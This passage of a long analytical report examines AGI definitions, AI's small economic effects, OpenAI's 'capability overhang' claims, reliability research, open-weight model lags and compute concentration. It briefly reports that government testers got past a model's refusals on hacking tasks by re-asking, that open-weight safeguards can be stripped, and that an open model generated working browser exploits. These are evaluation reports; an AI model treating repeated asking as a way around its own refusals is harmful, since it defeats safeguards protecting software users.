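Small economic effects could mean that AI lacks the necessary abilities, that people have been slow to use it, or that statisticians are missing the benefits. All three probably play a part. The failures on Epoch AI's work tasks show that some abilities are missing. Bick and colleagues found differences in AI use between people doing very similar work, which suggests slow adoption, because AI is equally capable whoever uses it. This evidence is not conclusive, since METR's first trial shows that people can use AI for a task without benefiting.

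RAND explains that GDP largely leaves out the value of chatbots and other digital services that people use for free. The AI Index estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was giving US consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid, or about 0.5% of US GDP. That is substantial, but adding it to the official figures would not make AI's small economic effect comparable to an industrial revolution.

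Heavy use is equally weak evidence that AI is highly capable. A billion people might ask a system for recipes and explanations because it is useful and convenient, even if it couldn't do their jobs. The product also affects how people use AI, as the single-prompt blog posts in Claude Code show. If Anthropic moved its chat users to Claude Code, delegation might rise substantially even if the model didn't improve.

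Use in the economy is best as evidence that AI can do particular things. If a firm sends out contracts that AI drafted, and clients and courts keep accepting them, then AI can draft contracts of that kind. If no firm does so, the model may not be capable enough, but it may also be too expensive, or firms' insurers may object.

### The impact definitions in late 2026

Carollo and colleagues argue that AI already appears to be a general-purpose technology, but that standard is much easier to meet than any impact definition of AGI.

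| Impact definition | Met by late 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI is doing most economically valuable work | No | In most tasks, fewer than half of US workers use generative AI at all |
| Cheap AI fully substitutes for human labour | No | Firms report few layoffs, and people still direct and check the work |
| World growth of 10% a year | No | The AI boom has raised US GDP by about 0.6% in total |
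| $100 billion in profit from AGI | Not in actual profits | Anthropic made an operating loss, and OpenAI had not expected an annual profit before 2029 |
| A transition comparable to the industrial revolution | Not so far | Effects on productivity and jobs are small |

The first three answers would hold even if the figures were far off. The profit criterion is less clear because it reportedly refers to the ability to generate profits, and nobody can determine that from a company's accounts while the company is spending heavily to grow.

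It is also too early to judge whether the transition Karnofsky described has begun. Modest growth in 2026 doesn't rule it out, because annual growth was modest during the industrial revolution too. The speed of adoption doesn't establish it either, because the early years of a J-curve and of a disappointing technology can produce the same statistics.

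## The gap between what AI can do and how it is used

OpenAI says AI has changed the economy so little because people use only a fraction of what its models can do. It uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them. If the overhang is large, AI is far more capable than one would infer from its economic effects in 2026, but if it is small, AI still can't do much of the work that employers need.

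### How the term changed

"Capability overhang" used to mean abilities that nobody had found yet, including dangerous ones. Willison (2023) quoted a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that GPT-4 had an overhang in this sense because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. OpenAI now uses the term mainly for abilities that its heaviest users already rely on and most people don't.

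This newer use dates from December 2025. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) claimed that organisations were now constrained mainly by their own readiness rather than by models or tools. In the same month, OpenAI predicted that progress towards AGI in 2026 would depend both on better models and on helping people use AI well. That prediction makes sense only if AGI is defined at least partly by impact. Under a capability definition, teaching people to use a model is not progress towards AGI, because the model stays the same.

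Other executives also discussed this gap. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the year was about closing it. The Decoder noted that Nadella had made a similar argument for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, kept hearing about the overhang at Davos.

In January 2026, OpenAI published two definitions of this gap within days of each other. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value people get from it. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI can do with how typical users use it. A large gap in value can remain even when there is no gap in use. For example, a law firm might use an AI contract drafter for every contract and still gain nothing, because each contract then waits a week for a partner's approval.

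### What OpenAI measured

*Ending the Capability Overhang* measures depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Models typically generate more of them for harder questions. OpenAI compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers because they all have access to the same reasoning models and tools.

| Comparison | Ratio of reasoning tokens |
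|---|---|
| 95th percentile of Plus users to the median user | 7 |
| The same, per message | Almost 3 |
| Average OpenAI employee to the typical Plus user | 15 |
| The same, per message | More than 5 |
| Leading countries to lagging countries, per user | 3 |

Heavy users seem to send a little over twice as many messages as the median user, as well as asking for more work in each one. Among the more than 70 countries compared, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI warns that this may partly reflect who subscribes, because $20 a month is a larger share of income in those three countries, and people who pay it may be unusually keen.

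Many people had also never tried ChatGPT's more advanced tools. According to OpenAI's enterprise report, among employees who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Among daily users, the figures were 3%, 1% and 1%, so most of the people who had never tried these tools did not use ChatGPT every day.

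All these figures compare users with each other, so they don't show how far even the heaviest users are from the limit of what AI can do. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote. If its models became twice as capable overnight and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow but the ratio would still be 7.

Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than results, since an AI can use many tokens on a problem and still fail to solve it. OpenAI tries to link usage to results with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Those who used AI for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. OpenAI concludes that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use".

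The survey doesn't establish that. A programmer has more work that suits AI than a receptionist does, so the programmer would use AI more and save more time even if the receptionist already used it for everything it could do. Workers also misjudge how much time they save. METR found that programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Differences between companies have grown since then. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares the 10% of business customers that use AI most with typical ones. The top group generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms in January, and 8.3 times as many by June. In the top group, 21% of weekly users also used plugins, which give AI access to company information and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms.

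Much of the increase probably comes from the switch to AI agents. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex was producing 64% of the text that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. AI News reports that an earlier OpenAI study found that firms differed most in their use of Codex, with leading firms sending 16 times as many messages per worker. An agent generates far more text than a chatbot because it carries out many steps, so a firm that moves a job from a chatbot to an agent will use many more tokens even if the finished work is the same.

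### OpenAI's interest and Evans's objection

OpenAI makes money when people use more AI, so it has a commercial reason to say that they use too little. *AI for self empowerment* asserts that AI's usefulness will grow directly with computing power, which OpenAI sells access to. *Ending the Capability Overhang* then describes the programmes that OpenAI offers to governments. The claim that people use too little AI also shifts the blame for disappointing results from the developer to its customers. None of this makes the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look for other interpretations of them.

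In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that talking about a gap between what models can do and what people do with them is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit. In other words, it doesn't meet a strong need for most of its users. Few of them pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day. Evans doubts that a better model would help people who can't think of anything to ask, and suspects that a chatbot is the wrong product for many purposes.

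Evans overstates his case when he describes these people as using ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sent 900 messages could have used it nearly every day, and someone who joined in November had little time to send any. But his main point doesn't depend on this. OpenAI's ratios count a person who never needs a contract as part of the overhang, even though that person isn't wasting an AI's ability to draft one.

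An overhang can also exist because the product is weak. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 became so much more useful in late 2025 because of changes to Claude Code, the harness around it, and not because of the model's release. If he is right, the model had abilities that people could not easily use until Anthropic improved the software, and users did not have to learn anything first. OpenAI's engineers similarly tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

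This counts as closing an overhang if capability is defined as a property of the model, because the model already had the ability and better software made it usable. If capability is defined as a property of the whole system, there was no such overhang to close, because the old system lacked the ability and Anthropic built a more capable one.

### Unused ability or missing ability

There are two main explanations for why people don't use AI more. OpenAI's is that AI can already do much more of their work, but they lack the training, tools or reorganised workplaces to benefit. (Slow institutional change, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would have the same effect.) The other is that AI lacks something that real work requires, even though it does well on tests.

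One possible reason for the gap is that models can't yet learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI companies spend heavily on training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. That training would be pointless if models were about to start learning such skills by themselves at work, as people do.

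Reliability is the strongest candidate for explaining this gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one that simulates airline customer service. To measure reliability separately from average success, they ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and introduced faults such as tools that stopped responding. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

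The models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of how often they were right overall, but on the general tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

Part of the lack of progress comes from the way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which equals 1 whether the model always succeeds or always fails. If a model improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, even though employers would prefer the improved model. The study also doesn't cover any models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results can't establish how reliable GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is.

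An AI saves more time when its users can predict its errors. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to draft a contract and three hours to check one, and an AI drafter gets nine contracts in ten right. If the lawyer can't tell which one is bad, she has to check all ten and redraft one, which takes an average of 3.4 hours per contract and saves only 36 minutes. If the AI always flagged its bad draft, she would only have to redraft that one, which would take an average of 24 minutes per contract and save 3.6 hours, six times as much, with the same 90% success rate.

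Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. An AI that deals with customers by itself has nobody to catch its errors.

Users worry about reliability. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people*. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that 27% named AI's errors as a concern, more than the 22% who named the loss of jobs and human autonomy. But these people were using Claude anyway, so we can't tell from the interviews how many others avoid AI because of its errors.

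### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

AI's errors are hard to predict partly because its performance is jagged, meaning very uneven across tasks that look equally hard to people. The economist Joshua Gans models how this affects adoption in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). His central assumption is that users know how good an AI is on average but not how good it is at the task in front of them.

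Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points on the line, which he calls knowledge points, the AI has the right answer. Between them it has to estimate by interpolation, drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander randomly between these points, so the estimate gets worse the further a task is from both of them. For a task at $x$, between knowledge points at $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is:

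$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at either knowledge point and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. The average error over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The pylons are the knowledge points, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span that the walker experiences is therefore:

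$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, she is right to refuse to cross, even though the bridge looks safe by the engineer's figure. Similarly, an AI's users spend most of their time in its largest gaps, because those gaps contain the most tasks. When knowledge points fall at random, the average task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

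### When refusing to use AI is rational

Gans models the decision to use the AI on a task by setting the benefit at $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, and the value of not using it at zero. Here $q$ is how much error the user can tolerate, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. If there are $\lambda$ knowledge points per unit of length, the average error is $1/(3\lambda)$. A user who can't see where the AI is reliable should therefore adopt it only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$.

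Suppose a law firm has a tolerance of 0.25, and its AI drafter has one knowledge point per unit of length. The table shows the firm's average gain per task, calculated from Gans's formulas.

| What the firm does | Gain per task |
|---|---|
| Expects from a benchmark that counts every gap equally | +0.33 |
| Uses the AI for everything | −0.33 |
| Does not use the AI | 0 |
| Uses the AI only where it can see that the AI is reliable | +0.26 |
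| Uses the AI for everything, after the number of knowledge points doubles | +0.33 |
| Uses the AI for everything, after developers space the original points evenly | +0.33 |

The AI looks worth using on the benchmark, but the firm would lose by relying on it for everything. The firm's refusal is therefore rational and need not reflect a failure of training or imagination. A firm with a tolerance of 0.5, perhaps because its contracts are easy to check, should adopt the same AI.

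The firm would also keep refusing the AI as it improves, until the number of knowledge points has grown by a third. This could explain why test scores can rise for years before a particular industry shows much interest.

Gans treats the scaling of AI models as an increase in the number of knowledge points. In the bridge example, doubling the number of pylons turns the spans into 1 metre and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres. The walker's falls to 3.4 metres, which is still higher because 80% of the walker's distance is on the longer spans. The first walker should now cross, but one with a 3-metre limit should still refuse, although the engineer's average is again below the limit. Scaling makes every gap smaller without making the gaps more even, so a much better model can still fail in surprising places.

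Developers can reduce the unevenness directly, for example by collecting data on the tasks where their model is weakest. If the builders of the original bridge moved the pylons to make every span 5 metres, the walker's average would fall from 6.8 to 5 metres without adding any pylons. When the gaps start out random, making them equal reduces the average error as much as doubling the number of knowledge points.

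Knowing where the AI works is valuable even if the AI doesn't improve. In the example, a firm that knows this would use the AI for about half of its tasks and gain 0.26 per task overall, whereas without that knowledge it wouldn't use the AI at all. The advantage shrinks as models improve: after the number of knowledge points doubles, knowing where the AI works adds only about 0.13 to what the firm would gain by using it for everything.

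Users have to learn where an AI is reliable by trying it, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. They may also have to start again with each new model. A firm that stopped using AI for tax questions after a bad experience in 2025 won't notice if the 2026 model answers them well.

The model is theoretical, and its most questionable assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People may mostly ask about common things, which are also what AI developers have the most data on. In that case, fewer tasks would fall in the large gaps than Gans assumes, and a benchmark full of obscure questions could make an AI look worse than users find it. The comparison also depends on the benchmark's design. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random from real work would include the large gaps in the right proportion.

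In Gans's account, an ability can also go unused because another ability is missing. The law firm's AI is good enough for about half of the firm's tasks, and the firm uses it for none of them. The ability to do those tasks is present and unused, as OpenAI says, but the firm can't use it safely because the AI can't indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

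The best test is to keep the model the same and give people good training and tools. If they then get much more out of the model, it already had the ability and they were not using it. If they still can't get acceptable work from it, the model lacks the ability. The reverse test is to give people a more reliable model but no extra help. Ideally, an experiment would do both by randomly assigning firms to an old or a new model and, separately, to training or no training.

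*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, comes close to the first test. All of the startups received access to frontier models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

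The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the firms that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but no more staff than the other firms. Both groups had the same models and technical training, so the case studies probably helped by showing firms where AI was useful. Kim and colleagues call the challenge of discovering these uses the mapping problem.

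This is good evidence that an overhang exists, and it doesn't rely on OpenAI's usage data. It is weaker evidence of the overhang's size in the rest of the economy. Startups have few established routines to change, and young companies can double their revenue by winning a handful of customers. The largest revenue gains were also among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have gained much less than the average.

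Individual users need less help when somebody has already defined the task. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Without AI, people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the difference was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The chat logs show that the more educated participants used the AI somewhat more effectively, but those with less education still got a great deal of help from it.

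The two experiments are fairly consistent. People can use AI for a task they are given, but find it harder to identify which parts of a business it could improve. Training people to write prompts may therefore do less to close the gap than OpenAI's emphasis on users suggests. Training them to judge the output is more promising, because people who are good at checking an AI's answers can find out where it is reliable. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats checking answers for accuracy and relevance as part of the skill of using AI.

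Epoch AI's work tasks are evidence that AI models still lack some abilities. The people who set up the test study AI for a living, yet even the best models completed none of the tasks to the standard expected of staff. A user who knew exactly where to apply those models would still have had to correct their work. But the models worked without human help, so the test doesn't show how much a skilled user could have achieved by working with them.

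## Who holds frontier capability and how fast it spreads

OpenAI measured the overhang among subscribers who all had the same models and tools. Comparisons between companies or countries are harder, because some can't use the best models and others can't afford to run them much. "Having" a capability can mean four things, and a capability can be widespread in one sense while only a handful of companies have it in another.

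### Four ways of having a capability

People possess a model if they have a copy of its weights, the parameters learned in training. They have permission to use it if whoever holds a copy accepts their requests. They can run it at scale if they own or rent enough computing power. Getting good work out of it also takes skill.

A law firm that subscribes to an AI contract drafter is allowed to use the model but doesn't have a copy of it, so the developer can change the model or close the firm's account. If the firm downloads an open-weight drafter instead, nobody can take it away, but the firm has to find the chips to run it.

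| | What many people have | What few people have |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Open-weight models | The best closed models |
| Permission | Public chatbots | Restricted and internal models |
| Computing power | Enough for a few agents | Enough for hundreds of thousands of agents |
| Skill | Getting help with a defined task | Reorganising a company around AI |

Even the leading AI companies do not have everything on this list. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models in the world, but Epoch AI finds that they get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

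Possession is the hardest of the four to reverse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Having the weights also helps honest users, who can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider will change.

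### Models the public cannot use

The most capable AI models are not public. In September 2026, days after Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI had arrived, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an internal model, not GPT-6 Astra, produced the proposed proof. OpenAI described the internal model as more capable than Astra, which it then used to formalise and verify the proof.

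Two months later, The Quantum Insider reported that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Anthropic possessed the model and the startup had permission to use it, but almost everyone else could not use it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof shows that an unreleased model can do remarkable things, but it doesn't show how far such models are ahead of publicly available ones. Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence of that gap. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, an outside review by Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software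 flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, so the public waited about two months for most purposes. But Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. People whose requests trigger the safeguards can use the product but don't get the frontier capability.

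### How far behind the followers are

Possession of frontier capability spreads mainly through open-weight models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is closely related to the lag of Chinese models behind American ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. This method favors open models because it counts them as having caught up even when their estimated scores are slightly lower. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

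The average score gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag can understate the difference in capability.

One reason is that progress comes in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in a June snapshot that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how recently closed models were at 51, not how long open models will take to reach 60. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and compare the lines, which reduces the effect of release dates.

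The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, its results implied that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two.

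CAISI is judging a foreign competitor, so one might suspect it of choosing unflattering tests. But it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a well-known science exam to check that it was running the model properly. The details also fit the explanation that V4 Pro does best on familiar kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
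| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science exam (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |

Some sources report almost no gap between the top American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's AI Index finds that it "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) gives the figure behind this, an American lead of 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the lead at around 3% in October.

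A 3% lead could be larger than it sounds, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Epoch's 8-point gap is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same gap would be only 0.7%. Lags in months don't have this problem, and they are closer to what a government or a rival company wants to know.

Most of the estimates in months are reasonably close together:

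| Measured by | Models | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Chinese | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI, hacking | Open-weight | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
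| AISI, hacking | Open-weight | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |

The newest figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in hacking in October. There is no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly. The hacking lag fell in AISI's tests, but in Epoch's it was near the top of AISI's range. When China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models.

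All of these figures probably understate the distance to the true frontier, because they leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

Even an accurately measured lag only gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous capability. By late October 2026, Epoch had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI describes the lag as the time defenders have before anyone can use today's frontier hacking ability without safeguards. Restricting Mythos Preview was useful if the organisations in Project Glasswing could fix their software in that time.

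### Prices and access

A capability also spreads when it gets cheaper. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, a drop by a factor of 45.

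That second figure is not the general rate of decline. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, so customers who need that ability can't get it for $0.28. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall capability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Customers save the most when they would otherwise use an expensive closed model for work that a less capable one can do.

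Access to fairly strong models is very widespread. More than a billion people use chatbots from American companies, most of them without paying. People can also run capable models at home, and Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Chinese developers have helped AI capability spread by publishing their models and charging little. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that other developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong argues that widespread use leads to improved versions, which attract more users. But people use far fewer models than they can download, and Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated" in the few most successful ones.

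Adoption also differs greatly between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI by the end of that year, compared with about 28% in the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories but ranked 24th. The rate was about 25% across the Global North and 14% in the Global South.

### Who owns the computing power

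Computing power is much more concentrated than access to chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling.

Cloud companies rent out most of their chips, so the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top laboratories together probably used less than half. The laboratories' share may rise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

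Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the difference in computing capacity between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

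Suppose both sites ran the same open-weight model, and each AI agent needed the equivalent of ten H100s. Horinger could run about 8,000 agents at once and Colossus 2 about 120,000. Colossus 2's owner could therefore do 14 times as much work with the same model.

China is unlikely to close this gap quickly by making its own chips. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Huawei has trouble getting. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese companies can still rent foreign chips through the cloud, so the ownership figures somewhat exaggerate their disadvantage.

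### Do leads last?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no country to hold a lasting lead in AI models. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and that nobody can keep secrets on that scale. It attributes the surprise over DeepSeek's success in early 2025 to treating AI like nuclear weapons, which are much harder to copy. The essay put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind in 2025, and nearly all measurements since then fit that estimate.

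They add, relying on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that a short lead in invention matters less than what a country does with the technology. Ding argues that the economic effects of a general-purpose technology depend mainly on how well companies and governments put it to productive use, wherever it was invented. In one case from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the United States' large supply of ordinary engineers who could spread new machinery from one industry to another.

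If Ding is right, China's more serious weakness in 2025 was that it lagged behind the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the US lead in these areas the real source of American advantage. Ding's thesis is about productive use throughout an economy, so the Emirates' high adoption rate doesn't count against it. A large share of people can use chatbots without much change in how firms work.

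The opposing case starts from the gap in spending on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways laboratories with a tenth of the computing power might keep up.

Laboratories with less computing power could invent better methods, and scarcity pushes them to be efficient. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and rich laboratories can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed most of the major innovations behind current models.

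Rivals could copy the leader. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a rival that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

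The most promising method is to train on the answers of a stronger model, loosely called distillation. It can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, and it takes surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens of text. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. But distillation works badly for models much smaller than the original, and a follower can't distil a model that its developer keeps private.

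Epoch concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold disadvantage but do not remove it. This explains why followers can stay a fairly constant distance behind. Commentators still disagree about what happens next. In the last week of November 2026, Gul (2026) stressed in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong developers against three leading American ones, while Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

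A constant lag might matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Its rival builds an equally good model four months later. If the model alone is enough for the speed-up, the rival's research then doubles in speed too, and the rival stays four months behind. But both now make twice as much progress in four months, so the gap in capability is twice as large.

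If the speed-up also depends on running huge numbers of agents, a rival with a tenth of the chips will get less of it, and its lag in months will grow too. Epoch considers this possible even if the gap in computing power stays the same. The measured lags don't yet show this, but they would show it late because they exclude the internal models that the leaders use first.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what the leader wants to do. It would help little in reorganising a country's industries, the kind of advantage Ding studies, but could greatly help an intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks before anyone has repaired them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for economic power but much weaker for uses that need only one organisation, a powerful model and a lot of chips.

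### Can AGI exist in private?

If a laboratory builds a system that meets every capability threshold but keeps it secret, AGI exists under a capability definition such as the Levels of AGI. It doesn't yet exist under an impact definition, unless the laboratory's private use of the system already changes the world enough.

Defining AGI by capability seems right for safety, as it did for the banned system, and a private system could also act harmfully inside the laboratory. This definition also fits ordinary usage, since the first working aeroplane was an aeroplane before the public could fly in one. But people who announce that "AGI is here" usually imply something about what the public can now do, and a private system doesn't justify that implication.

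A capability definition also has to be applied to one system at a time. AGI Society objects to counting the proposed Navier–Stokes proof as evidence about Astra, since a different model produced it. If OpenAI's internal model is very good at mathematics and its public model is better at operating a computer, the company has both abilities, but perhaps no single system does. Only a definition that uses a plural, like the charter's "systems", might let the company count both abilities together.

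Scarce computing power makes the charter's definition harder to apply. Suppose an AI can do any office job as well as a typical worker, but needs so many chips that the whole world could run only 100,000 copies. It would qualify as AGI under any definition that tests one task at a time. It is less clear whether it could "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because it could do each job but there would be far too few copies to do most of them. Someone who reads the charter as a claim about ability should say whether they mean the ability to do each job or the capacity to do most of the work.

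Outsiders would also have trouble finding out about a private AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that laboratories are best placed to track how much of their own research AI has automated, but competition and worries about regulation may make them reluctant to share the figures. They suggest common standards for measuring this automation, so that laboratories could share the results if coordination became necessary. Without something like this, the public might not learn that AGI had been reached until later, even under a definition that developers could test on the day they finished training.

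## Whether AGI already exists

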